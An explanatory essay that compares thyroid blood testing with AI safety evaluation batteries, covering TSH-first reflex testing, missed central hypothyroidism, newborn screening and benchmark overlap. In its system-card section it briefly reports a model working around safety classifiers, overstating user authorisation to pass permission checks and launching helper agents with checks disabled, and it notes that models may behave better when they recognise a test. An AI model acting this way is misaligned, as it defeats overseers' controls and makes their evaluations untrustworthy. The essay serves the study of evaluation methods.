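# Thyroid test panels and AI safety evaluation batteries: how to combine several tests and what a normal result shows

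## What thyroid tests and AI safety evaluations measure

The thyroid is a gland at the front of the neck whose hormones regulate the metabolism of nearly every cell in the body. In hypothyroidism, the gland makes too little hormone, and people tend to feel tired and cold and to gain weight. Doctors check the gland with blood tests, mainly for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) and free thyroxine (free T4), and sometimes for antibodies against the gland. Soh and Aw's *Laboratory Testing in Thyroid Conditions* cites a 2013 report that 59 million TSH tests were ordered each year in the United States.

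Companies that build large AI models also run a set of tests, called an evaluation battery, before releasing a model. They read the results together to judge whether the model is safe for a stated use, and publish them in a document called a system card. In both fields, it is easy to conclude too much from a single good result.

*Thyroid testing in primary hypothyroidism* (Ambasta, Grenet and colleagues, 2025) describes a 40-year-old woman with fatigue, weight gain, constipation, brittle nails and a dislike of the cold. She has read about the thyroid online and asks her doctor for a "complete thyroid panel". The doctor orders a TSH test, the result is high, and a diagnosis of hypothyroidism follows. What could she conclude if her TSH were normal and she were still tired? Similarly, what could a company choosing an AI model conclude from reading that one candidate produced no harmful output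 on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for grading the replies?

From a normal result, the patient can conclude that her thyroid is probably making enough hormone, provided her pituitary gland works. She can't conclude that she is well, because fatigue and weight gain have many causes and the test checks for only one. The company can conclude less, only that the graders found nothing harmful in that version of the model's replies to those prompts, with the safeguards active at the time. It still doesn't know whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, how the model behaves during a long, unmonitored task, or whether a persistent user could get round its refusals.

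Both results are "normal", and yet the patient's supports a much wider conclusion. The reason lies in physiology.

### The feedback loop

The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases thyrotropin-releasing hormone. That hormone makes the pituitary, a small gland just beneath the brain, release thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). TSH travels through the blood to the thyroid and makes it produce and secrete thyroxine (T4) and a smaller amount of triiodothyronine (T3). T3 is the more active hormone, but tissues outside the thyroid make about 80% of it from T4, according to Van Uytfanghe, Ehrenkranz and colleagues (2023) in *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)*.

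Thyroid hormone completes the feedback loop by suppressing the release of TRH from the hypothalamus and TSH from the pituitary. If the thyroid starts to fail, it makes less hormone, so the pituitary is less suppressed and TSH rises. If the thyroid makes too much hormone, TSH falls.

The two quantities do not move in step. To a fair approximation,

log(TSH) = a − b × (free T4),

where a and b differ somewhat from person to person. Each equal step down in free T4 therefore multiplies TSH by the same factor. If one step doubles it, three steps raise it eightfold. Soh and Aw acknowledge that some researchers have reservations about this formula, but they point to a study of 13,379 people in which it largely held. It explains why doctors look at TSH first. A shortfall of hormone too small to stand out in a free T4 result can produce a conspicuous rise in TSH, and TSH often leaves its normal range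 while free T4 is still inside its own.

Physiologists understand the mechanism that lets doctors infer a healthy thyroid from a normal TSH, and they know when that inference fails. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues state that TSH is a valid measure of thyroid status only if the hypothalamus and pituitary are intact. In central hypothyroidism, which is rare, one of those two has failed, and TSH is often normal even though the patient is short of thyroid hormone.

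No comparable mechanism connects a model's replies on a benchmark to its behavior elsewhere. An evaluator who infers one from the other relies on the test resembling the real setting. That may be reasonable, but it is a weaker basis for the inference, and nobody can yet list the conditions under which the inference fails, as an endocrinologist can for TSH.

### A signal, a hormone and a cause

The TSH level reflects how strongly the pituitary is signaling the thyroid to make hormone, and the doctor infers the state of the thyroid from that.

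Free T4 is the part of the thyroid hormone T4 that is available to act on the tissues. Nearly all the T4 in the blood is attached to carrier proteins, and only about 0.03% circulates free. Laboratories used to measure total T4, but pregnancy and oestrogen raise the amount of carrier protein, so total T4 rises even in a woman whose thyroid is working as before. Free T4 is a better guide to thyroid function, but such a small quantity is hard to measure, so most laboratories estimate it indirectly.

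TPO antibodies attach to thyroid peroxidase, an enzyme that the gland uses to make its hormones, and are a sign of autoimmune disease. According to Soh and Aw, levels are nearly always high in Hashimoto's thyroiditis, an autoimmune disease that can destroy the gland's ability to make hormone. But 5–20% of the general population also have the antibodies, and many of those people have a thyroid that works normally. A positive result therefore suggests a possible cause of thyroid trouble and a higher risk of it later, but doesn't measure how well the gland works now. Ambasta and colleagues think the test seldom changes what a doctor does. In their vignette, the patient has a high TSH and a low free T4, and the doctor explains why she doesn't need the antibody test.

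The laboratory prints a reference interval beside each TSH and free T4 result, showing the range that holds the middle 95% of results in a reference population. Doctors use these intervals to define two grades of underactive thyroid, both with a TSH above its interval. Free T4 is below its interval in overt hypothyroidism and within it in subclinical hypothyroidism. "Subclinical" describes only the laboratory results, although it sounds like a description of how the patient feels. Some people with subclinical hypothyroidism have vague symptoms and others have none.

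Van Uytfanghe and colleagues point out that the name "thyroid function tests" fits only untreated patients. Once a woman takes levothyroxine, a manufactured form of T4, the blood sample, assay and units stay the same, but a normal TSH now means that her dose is about right. Her own thyroid may be making no hormone at all.

### How much a result should change a doctor's mind

Four terms describe how far a test result ought to move a judgement. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. Pretest probability is how likely the condition was before anyone knew the result, and a doctor forms it from symptoms, age, family history and how common the condition is. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting that result if the condition is present, divided by the probability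 of getting it if the condition is absent. (Laboratory staff also use "sensitivity" for the smallest amount of a substance that an assay can detect, which is a separate matter.)

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have symptoms that suggest hypothyroidism, and 50 of them have it. They all take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures don't describe any real TSH assay.

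| | Hypothyroid | Not hypothyroid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Normal result | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The pretest probability of hypothyroidism is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Of the 140 people with an abnormal result, 45 (32%) are hypothyroid. Of the 860 with a normal result, 5 (about 0.6%) are.

Likelihood ratios give the same answers in fewer steps. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 for an abnormal result and 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, for a normal one. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. The starting odds here are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. An abnormal result changes them to 9 to 19, which is the same 32% as before, and a normal result changes them to 1 to 171.

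In this group, an abnormal result is right about a third of the time, though many people would expect nine times in ten from a test described as "90% accurate". Healthy patients so outnumber hypothyroid ones that the tenth of them flagged by mistake outnumber the hypothyroid patients flagged correctly. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had been hypothyroid, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would have flagged 450 of them and 50 healthy patients, and an abnormal result would have been right 90% of the time.

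### What an AI evaluation battery contains

An AI safety battery has three kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, particularly dangerous things such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Behavioural evaluations measure how it tends to behave, for example whether it lies or goes beyond what a user authorised. Safeguard evaluations measure how well the protections around the model withstand attack.

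Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example. Both names refer to the same trained model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields and is available to vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The September card covers seven areas: the catastrophic risks named in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities.

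Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level of capability it calls CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

The behavioural findings in the same card were mixed. An automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and less than in Mythos 5. When the company monitored its internal use of the model, it found rare cases in which the model had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, the model launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs the company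 monitored.

The card also reports a test similar to the benchmark in the opening example. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1 harmful requests, each in a single message, and it gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The same model did better on the company's own chat site, where standing instructions precede every conversation. A score of "no harmful output" therefore describes a model together with its instructions and filters. Anyone who relies on that score while using the model without them makes the same mistake as a doctor who reads a treated patient's TSH as a measure of how well her thyroid works on its own. To prevent this, Anthropic states in each section which configuration it tested.

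In one test described in the card, Anthropic examined whether a "helpful-only" variant, a version without safeguards, could run an online influence campaign on its own. Its score was in the range that the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive rather than positive because the campaign's targets were simulated people and the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning that scores had bunched near the top and no longer separated a strong model from a stronger one. Both objections are fair, but they would also have applied to a reassuring score, and a reader may wonder whether anyone would have raised them then.

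### Where the four terms fit and where they do not

Sensitivity and specificity also apply to one part of the battery. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block those in forbidden areas. Exchanges take the place of patients, and a developer can gather thousands of them, label each as harmful or harmless, and fill in a table like the one for the thyroid. Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges the classifier blocks, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it lets through. Anthropic describes the usual trade-off between them in cybersecurity, where it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had grown more capable, and accepts that the classifiers will continue to block some benign work as a result.

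Developers cannot compute the sensitivity of an alignment audit's verdict on a whole model. To do so, they would need a large number of models already shown by other means to be misaligned, so they could count how many the audit caught. No such collection exists. Developers can train a few flawed models on purpose and check whether their tests detect the flaws, which helps, but this gives them far fewer cases than the 50 hypothyroid patients in even a toy table.

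AI safety work also uses pretest probability, though seldom under that name. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. The argument draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models, how the company trained the current ones, and the alignment assessment. The first two are grounds for a belief held before any test result comes in, and the third is the test. Because the report uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" for its claims, a reader can follow the direction of the argument but cannot calculate the probability of misalignment after the test.

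### How the parts correspond

Set side by side, the two practices match roughly as follows.

| Part | Thyroid testing | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test | TSH, free T4, TPO antibodies | Evaluations of capability, behaviour and safeguards |
| Limit | Edge of the reference interval | Threshold in the developer's safety policy |
| Symptom | Fatigue, weight gain, feeling cold | Bad conduct that people notice in use or in outside testing |
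| Interference | A biotin supplement that distorts the assay | A model's recognition that it is in a test |
| Treatment | Levothyroxine | Stronger safeguards, restricted access, retraining or delay |

The limits in the table are set in different ways. A reference interval comes from measurements of people without thyroid disease, whereas a developer's threshold comes from a judgement about how much harm a capability could do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, released on 3 September, describes the model as the company's first to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By that account, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. Somebody still has to decide which test scores show that a model poses this danger. In *Fable and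 Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this step is rigorous. He calls Anthropic's judgements at the margin "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the second biology threshold. He grants that most of the decisions come out well and agrees with the company's verdict on biology, but objects that an outsider cannot tell in advance what would have changed it.

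Symptoms are also discovered differently. A tired patient often goes to the doctor before having any tests. With a model, reports of problems have to come from users, monitors and outside testers. These reports can still outweigh the results of the test battery. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

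The match is weakest in the row for interference. Biotin, a vitamin in some hair and nail supplements, can lower a TSH result and raise a free T4 result in assays that use biotin in their own chemistry, regardless of what the tester hopes to see. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which can bias the result towards the one the tester hopes to see. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment that its models' awareness of being tested may be more common, and their covert capabilities stronger, than it believes.

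Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that the thyroid no longer makes, but it doesn't repair the gland. Safeguards likewise leave the capability in the model. OpenAI responded to the Critical rating by strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions and releasing the model. It then depended on those protections much as a patient depends on her tablets.

This is all argument by analogy, and nothing about the pituitary is evidence about a language model. But evaluators can learn from thyroid testing how sound-looking results have misled careful people, and can check for each of these problems in their own work. AI researchers already borrow methods from medicine and psychology. From medicine they take the controlled trial, comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not, and from psychology they take test theory, the statistics behind exams and questionnaires. Thyroid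 testing is a useful addition because its failures are so well documented. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues catalogue dozens of drugs, several kinds of antibody and a handful of inherited protein variants that can each disturb a result, in many cases with the direction of the error and the laboratory's remedy. AI evaluation does not yet have a catalogue of that quality.

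## Choosing the tests and their order

A doctor who suspects an underactive thyroid can order every thyroid test at once, or order one and have the laboratory run another depending on the result. Most guidance recommends testing in stages, starting with TSH, because a small change in thyroid hormone causes a large change in TSH. But this approach can miss a certain kind of case, a problem that also matters for anyone planning to test AI models in stages.

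### Why TSH comes first

Across the population, the normal range of free T4 spans a factor of two or three, while that of TSH spans more than a factor of ten. Jing, Moyd and Zhang (2026), in *Signal Amplification in the HPT Axis*, attribute the difference to the hypothalamus and pituitary, which turn a small percentage change in thyroid hormone into a much larger percentage change in TSH, in the opposite direction. When free T4 (or an index of it) doubled, TSH fell about 50-fold in one study, about 160-fold in another, and about 300-fold in some people who took T4 for an experiment.

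A hypothetical woman has a usual free T4 of 16 picomoles per litre (pmol/L) and a usual TSH of 1.5 milliunits per litre (mU/L). A rise in her free T4 from 10 to 20 pmol/L would cut her TSH 64-fold, which is towards the low end of those estimates. If the relation is exactly log-linear, then as her thyroid begins to fail, each 1 pmol/L drop in free T4 multiplies her TSH by about 1.52, the tenth root of 64.

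| Free T4 (normal 12–22 pmol/L) | TSH (normal 0.3–4.5 mU/L) | What the laboratory flags |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 | Nothing |
| 13 | 5.2 | TSH only |
| 10 | 18 | Both |

Her free T4 has dropped from 16 to 13 pmol/L, which is less than a fifth. It still looks normal because the laboratory compares it with other people's results and has no record of her earlier level. Her TSH has more than tripled and is out of range. A doctor who had ordered only free T4 would have missed the change.

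Jing and colleagues describe large studies that compared different people and found a curve rather than a straight line. In one, the curve was flatter in the middle of the free T4 range and steeper at both ends. In another, of 152,261 people, two overlapping S-shaped curves fitted best. The study of 13,379 people mentioned earlier took at least six pairs of measurements from each person, and within most individuals a straight line fitted better than a curve. Jing and colleagues suggest that the curve may appear when researchers pool many people whose own lines have different slopes.

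The regression line in *TSH Measurement and Its Implications for Personalised Clinical Decision-Making*, based on 150 healthy people, is far flatter than the rise in TSH within one person as free T4 falls. On that line, someone with 3 pmol/L less free T4 than her neighbour would have a TSH at most about 10% higher. Healthy people settle at different levels of both hormones, so comparing two of them doesn't reliably show what happens when one person's gland fails. The case for testing TSH first depends only on the steep rise within a person, for which there is good evidence.

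A test this responsive also picks up changes unrelated to disease. TSH peaks between two and four in the morning and tends to be higher in winter. In *Within-Person Variation in Serum Thyrotropin Concentrations*, van der Spoel, Roelfsema and van Heemst (2021) cite American data in which the upper limit of normal was 6.06 mU/L in December and 4.31 mU/L in August. By those limits, the woman's result of 5.2 mU/L would be normal in December but high in August.

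### The reflex sequence

NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England, recommends that doctors consider measuring only TSH at first in adults, unless they suspect pituitary disease. If TSH is normal, testing stops. If it is high, the laboratory measures free T4 in the same sample to distinguish overt from subclinical hypothyroidism. If it is low, the laboratory measures free T4 and free T3, because the gland may be overactive.

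The TPO antibody test comes last, and only for some patients. NICE suggests considering it for adults with a high TSH and advises against repeating it. The result helps explain the cause of the high TSH and affects follow-up. For adults with untreated subclinical hypothyroidism, NICE suggests yearly blood tests if antibodies are raised, and tests every two or three years if nothing points to underlying thyroid disease.

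This is reflex testing, in which the laboratory follows a fixed rule to decide what to do next. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* distinguishes it from "reflective" testing, in which a laboratory specialist uses the results and the patient's clinical details to decide what to add. Reflex testing is cheaper and more consistent, but it takes into account only the factors that its designers included in the rule.

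*Thinking Through Testing for Primary Thyroid Disease* (Nelson, 2025), an editorial in *American Family Physician*, advises doctors to start with TSH, add other tests if the TSH result shows a need for them, and avoid routine full panels. Nelson notes that about 4.6% of Americans have hypothyroidism, nearly all of it subclinical, while in one study 18% to 25% of patients had a thyroid test within a year. When panel results disagree, patients worry and doctors order more tests, often with no benefit, and some patients receive treatment they do not need.

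Alisik, Ates and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Impact of Predefined Reflex Testing Algorithms on Thyroid Function*, estimated how much testing a TSH-first rule would save by applying it to 60,656 past testing sessions from a Turkish hospital. TSH was normal in 89.8% of sessions. Doctors had ordered 49,858 free T4 tests, and the rule would have called for 6,205. It would also have corrected some omissions, since doctors had not ordered 666 of those 6,205 tests.

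The tests are cheap, so much of the benefit of running fewer comes from avoiding false alarms. A reference interval is set so that 5% of healthy people fall outside it. The rule would have dropped 44,319 of the free T4 tests that doctors ordered. If all of those patients had been healthy, about 2,200 would still have received an abnormal result.

The rule is widely accepted, but there is little direct evidence for it. The National Guideline Centre reviewed the research for NICE in *Thyroid function tests* and found no study that compared testing strategies. The committee relied on its own experience that free T4 is seldom abnormal when TSH is normal. The prices it had were £2.15 for TSH, £2.10 for free T4, £3.12 for free T3 and £3.04 for drawing blood. With the Turkish proportions of normal and abnormal results, reflex testing would cost about £2.50 a patient, compared with £4.25 for measuring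 TSH and free T4 in everyone, excluding the cost of drawing blood. Alisik and colleagues did not measure how much disease the rule would have missed. A few doctors reject the approach outright, and *Clinical thyroidology* argues that a test whose own guidelines warn of 14 pitfalls is the wrong one to use.

### What a normal TSH can hide

*Panhypopituitarism Presenting as Myxedema Coma Unveiling Sheehan's Syndrome* (Eid and Toft, 2025) describes a 46-year-old woman who went to hospital after weeks of fatigue. Her blood pressure was unstable, her sodium was dangerously low, and her TSH was normal. Doctors diagnosed adrenal failure and transferred her to intensive care elsewhere. There she was drowsy and confused, with slow speech, thick dry skin and swelling around the eyes, all of which suggested severe hypothyroidism. Her TSH was 0.96, within the laboratory's range of 0.3 to 4, but her free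 T4 was too low for the assay to detect.

Eighteen years earlier, she had bled heavily after giving birth, which damaged her pituitary. She could not breastfeed afterwards and her periods never returned. Eid and Toft attribute an 18-year delay in diagnosis to the condition, but she had no medical evaluation in that time, so the TSH test can have caused only the confusion at the first hospital. She improved quickly once doctors gave her thyroxine.

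A damaged pituitary can produce a normal TSH result. Her thyroid hormone was so low that a healthy pituitary would have pushed TSH far above the normal range, so her "normal" result was much too low for her condition. The pituitary may also release TSH molecules that stimulate the thyroid only weakly. The assay counts these molecules but does not measure how well they work.

Central hypothyroidism accounts for about 1% of hypothyroidism, and Eid and Toft put its prevalence at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 80,000. The reflex rule systematically misses many of these patients because their TSH is normal and the rule adds free T4, the test that would find the disease, only after an abnormal TSH. Repeating the TSH test or using a more precise assay would not help.

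NICE deals with this by telling doctors to order TSH and free T4 together when they suspect pituitary disease. It suggests the same for children, because they more often have a central cause and find repeated blood samples distressing. *Italian guidelines for the management of adult individuals with primary hypothyroidism* makes a similar exception for pituitary disease and for patients on drugs that affect TSH. Both exceptions depend on somebody asking the right questions first. A few questions about this woman's last pregnancy would have been enough to raise the suspicion of pituitary disease.

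### Two ways to screen newborns

A newborn has no medical history and few recognisable symptoms, so the choice of first test matters more. A baby who lacks thyroid hormone can suffer lasting brain damage, which early treatment largely prevents. Screening newborns for hypothyroidism began in Quebec in 1974 with a measurement of total T4 in dried blood spots (Garrelfs, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Newborn screening for central congenital hypothyroidism*). A low T4 can reveal hypothyroidism whether the fault lies in the thyroid or in the pituitary.

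A low total T4 can also be harmless. Some babies are born with little thyroxine-binding globulin (TBG), the main protein that carries T4 in the blood, so their total T4 is low even though their tissues get all the hormone they need. TBG deficiency caused so many false alarms that most countries switched to measuring TSH once the assays improved. Measuring TSH detects primary hypothyroidism, which affects about 1 baby in 2,000 to 3,000, faster and with fewer false alarms, but it misses central hypothyroidism.

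The Dutch programme still uses T4 as its first test. It measures total T4 in every baby, then TSH in the fifth with the lowest T4 and TBG in roughly the lowest twentieth. Dividing T4 by TBG gives a rough substitute for free T4, so a baby who only lacks TBG, the carrier protein, no longer appears ill. In *Diagnosis and Management of Central Congenital Hypothyroidism*, Lauffer, Zwaveling-Soonawala and colleagues (2021) report that the programme has found central disease in about 1 in 16,400 births over two decades. Including 29 children it probably missed would bring the figure closer to 1 in 13,000.

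In the programme's first years, the figure was about 1 in 106,000. Lauffer and colleagues think the rise came from better detection rather than from the disease becoming more common. Partly because the early figures were low, people had concluded that screening for central disease was hardly worthwhile. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using tests that cannot detect a kind of failure to conclude that it is rare.

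The Dutch programme still has many false alarms as a result. Only 21% of the babies it refers for suspected central disease turn out to have it, so there are nearly four false alarms for every true case. Most false alarms now come from babies who are ill or slightly premature, and from healthy babies whose T4 is naturally low. TBG deficiency was the main cause until the programme changed its TBG limit in 2021.

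*Neonatal Screening for Congenital Hypothyroidism* points out that a T4-first programme also misses some babies, those whose T4 is normal while their TSH is high or rises late. Even so, Garrelfs and colleagues report that the Dutch T4-first programme detects primary disease as well as TSH-based programmes do. They also cite a 2005 analysis in which finding each affected baby cost about $6,850 with T4-first screening and roughly $10,200 with TSH-based screening, partly because TSH tests cost more than T4 tests.

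Cherella and Wassner (2017), in *Congenital hypothyroidism*, thought the case for screening newborns for central hypothyroidism was incomplete, because no study had clearly shown that early treatment improves outcomes. They also gave the best reason for screening, which is that about 75% of affected babies lack other pituitary hormones too, and some of those deficiencies can be fatal. Later evidence has strengthened the case, although no one has run a randomised trial. Garrelfs and colleagues describe a Dutch comparison in which children with isolated central disease who had early treatment scored as well on IQ tests as their healthy siblings. Children with several hormone deficiencies scored about eight points lower than their siblings.

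Israel's newborn screening programme shows how a referral rule can waste a useful test result. Laboratories measure T4 in every newborn and then TSH in those with the lowest tenth of T4 results, but doctors refer a baby only if TSH is abnormal. Researchers looked back at 44 children with central hypothyroidism who had gone through this screening. In 86% of them, T4 had been low enough to trigger the TSH test, but this sign of the disease was not enough for a referral.

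### Testing a gland under challenge

Some weaknesses don't show until an organ works harder than usual, which is why doctors use exercise tests for the heart. The TRH stimulation test applies the same idea to the pituitary. A doctor injects thyrotropin-releasing hormone (TRH) and measures TSH before the injection and half an hour after. If the pituitary is healthy, TSH rises sharply.

In *The TRH test provides valuable information in the diagnosis of central hypothyroidism* (2023), Christensen, Smith and colleagues reviewed the tests of 359 Danish patients with pituitary disease. Resting TSH did not help distinguish the 39 patients whom doctors diagnosed with central hypothyroidism (median 1.5) from the others (median 1.4). After a TRH injection, TSH rose to a median of 3.3 times its starting level in the diagnosed patients and 6.1 times in the others.

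The test was most useful for patients with low T4 whose diagnosis was in doubt. Of 78 such patients, doctors ruled out central hypothyroidism in 42 because TSH had risen well. Among those they could follow, average T4 later returned to the normal range, and only three of the 42 later developed the condition without having had surgery. The test added nothing useful for 281 of the 359 patients (78%), because their T4 was normal or they were awaiting treatment for a tumour.

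Endocrinologists disagree about the TRH test, and these results leave room for doubt. The doctors had already seen the TRH results when they made the diagnoses, so Christensen and colleagues judged the test against diagnoses that were partly based on it. The later recovery in T4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people selected for one low reading tend to have a higher one next time, whatever is wrong with them. The hospital treated any rise of more than threefold as normal, yet the median rise among patients with the diagnosis was 3.3-fold, so at least half of them had a normal result. A resting T4 measurement, corrected for TBG, matched the final diagnosis better than the TRH test did. The injection also has side effects, mostly brief, such as sweating and dizziness, though one patient had a sudden bleed or loss of blood supply in the pituitary that may have been related.

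The test may be better at showing what kind of central disease a patient has. Lauffer and colleagues report that a delayed rise in TSH suggests a shortage of several pituitary hormones. They also describe a genetic form of central hypothyroidism in which the response is normal, so a normal response cannot exclude the disease.

AI evaluators have a similar reason to go beyond ordinary conditions. A model's refusal to explain how to break into a network does not show whether it could explain it. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's full capability, which they call elicitation. They may train away the refusals, give the model tools, allow it many attempts, or spend weeks improving the instructions. For example, Anthropic used the "helpful-only" variant in its test of influence campaigns.

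A weak response is easier to interpret in the TRH test than in elicitation. The TRH test has a standard dose, a standard waiting time and a roughly known healthy response, while elicitation has none of these. If a model still fails after a week's work, the evaluator cannot be sure whether it lacks the capability or whether a better team would have elicited it in a second week. Evaluators also treat a weak response to elicitation as reassuring, whereas doctors treat a weak response to TRH as a warning, so poor elicitation makes a model look safer.

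AI evaluations risk the same circularity as the Danish study. If evaluators define a model's true capability as the best score they obtained, they cannot use that score to show that their elicitation worked. To show that, they would need a model whose capability they knew by some other means.

Christensen and colleagues suggest reserving the TRH test for patients whose T4 is already low. Tests for dangerous capabilities should not follow that order. Elicitation has to be part of the first test, because a model that refuses everything will show no dangerous capability without it, and the evaluator would then have no reason to try harder.

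### How far AI safety benchmarks overlap

Evaluators can choose among dozens of safety benchmarks, many of which may measure much the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) examined the overlap among eight such benchmarks, using the answers of up to 192 language models to more than 5,000 test questions. The method, item response theory, comes from human testing, where researchers use it to estimate a person's ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty.

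They used the two-parameter version, which gives the probability that a model passes a question:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level of whatever the benchmark measures, and b is the question's difficulty. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination parameter, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing changes around that point. "Passing" usually means refusing a harmful request, though on one benchmark it means answering a harmless request that looks harmful.

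Two questions of difficulty 0 can differ in how well they separate models. If the first has a discrimination of 2, a model at θ = 1 passes it 88% of the time and a model at θ = −1 passes it 12% of the time. If the second has a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the first question separates the two models far better. A question's usefulness also depends on which model is taking the test. The information in a question is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing, and it is greatest when the outcome is least certain. The first question gives only about a fourteenth as much information about a model at θ = 2 as about a model at θ = 0.

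This allows a form of sequential testing in which a computer picks the most informative question for its current estimate of θ, scores the answer, updates the estimate and picks again. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, at 1–3% of the cost of the full benchmark. The advantage shrank as tests grew longer, and by 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

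To find out how many different things the benchmarks measure, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each of 134 models a separate θ for each benchmark. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could account for the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Benchmark | Designed to test | Factor | Method of grading |
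|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed | Language model |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model |
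| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness | Classifier |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm | Matching of set phrases |
| Health-ORSC | Judging harm in context | Contextual harm | Matching of set phrases |

A benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it adds to a battery. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet they fall under three different factors. Each grading method appears under only one factor, so some of what looks like shared behaviour may come from the graders instead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of patterns in the data and say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three.

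The finding that one factor is not enough looks more secure, and it is the one that matters for choosing tests. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so either one predicts about 79% of the variance in the other, and an evaluator who has run the first learns little from the second. OR-Bench-Hard adds much more, because it would expose a model that does well on HarmBench simply by refusing nearly everything. TruthfulQA adds different information, since the truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

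Two tests that agree in ordinary cases may still disagree in the rare case that an evaluator most wants to catch, so agreement alone is not a good reason to drop one of them. In almost everybody, for example, TSH predicts whether free T4 will be normal. Free T4 might therefore look redundant in a typical group of patients, but dropping it would remove the test that finds central hypothyroidism.

The number of models makes this worse. A random group of 192 newborns would have about a 1% chance of including one with central hypothyroidism, so even a perfect test for the disease would almost certainly give the same result for every baby. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions that every model passed or every model failed, which is sensible when the aim is to tell those models apart. They warn that the chosen questions may not remain informative for future models. For a safety alarm,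 a question that every model has passed so far may be well worth keeping.

### In sequence or all at once

Whether to run a second test after a normal first result depends on a few quantities. Let p be the probability that a serious problem is still there, s the chance that the second test finds it, and L the loss that finding it would prevent. On the other side, let c be the cost of the test, f the chance of a false alarm, and A the cost of following one up. The second test is worth running if

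p × s × L > c + f × A.

If p is 1 in 50,000 for an adult with a normal TSH and no sign of pituitary disease, and free T4 always finds the problem, the health service would spend roughly £123,000 for each case it found. That includes £2.10 per person for the free T4 test and about 36 pence per person for false alarms, assuming that 5% of people get one and that each leads to one more blood draw and a repeat of both tests. The real figure would be higher, because some false alarms lead to scans and specialist visits. TSH-first testing is a reasonable policy on these numbers, provided that doctors look for signs of pituitary disease.

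The numbers can come out very differently for an AI model. Suppose, using invented figures, that an automated test costs $20,000 to run and raises a false alarm one time in ten. Each false alarm costs $300,000 in staff time and delay, so the expected cost of using the test is $50,000. If the test catches half of all cases of a failure that would cost $500 million after release, it pays for itself whenever the chance of that failure is above 1 in 5,000. Few evaluators could say with confidence that a new model's chance of serious failure is lower than that. When tests are this cheap relative to the harm, it makes sense to run them all, as long as each one measures something the others don't.

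The ten-question adaptive test estimates a model's general level efficiently, but it can't replace this, because a dangerous failure may appear on only one question. HarmBench had 296 usable questions in the study, so ten drawn at random would have about a 3% chance of including any particular one. Short tests suit frequent checks during training, when a developer wants to know whether a model's general behaviour has shifted. Before release, the developer can run all 296 questions.

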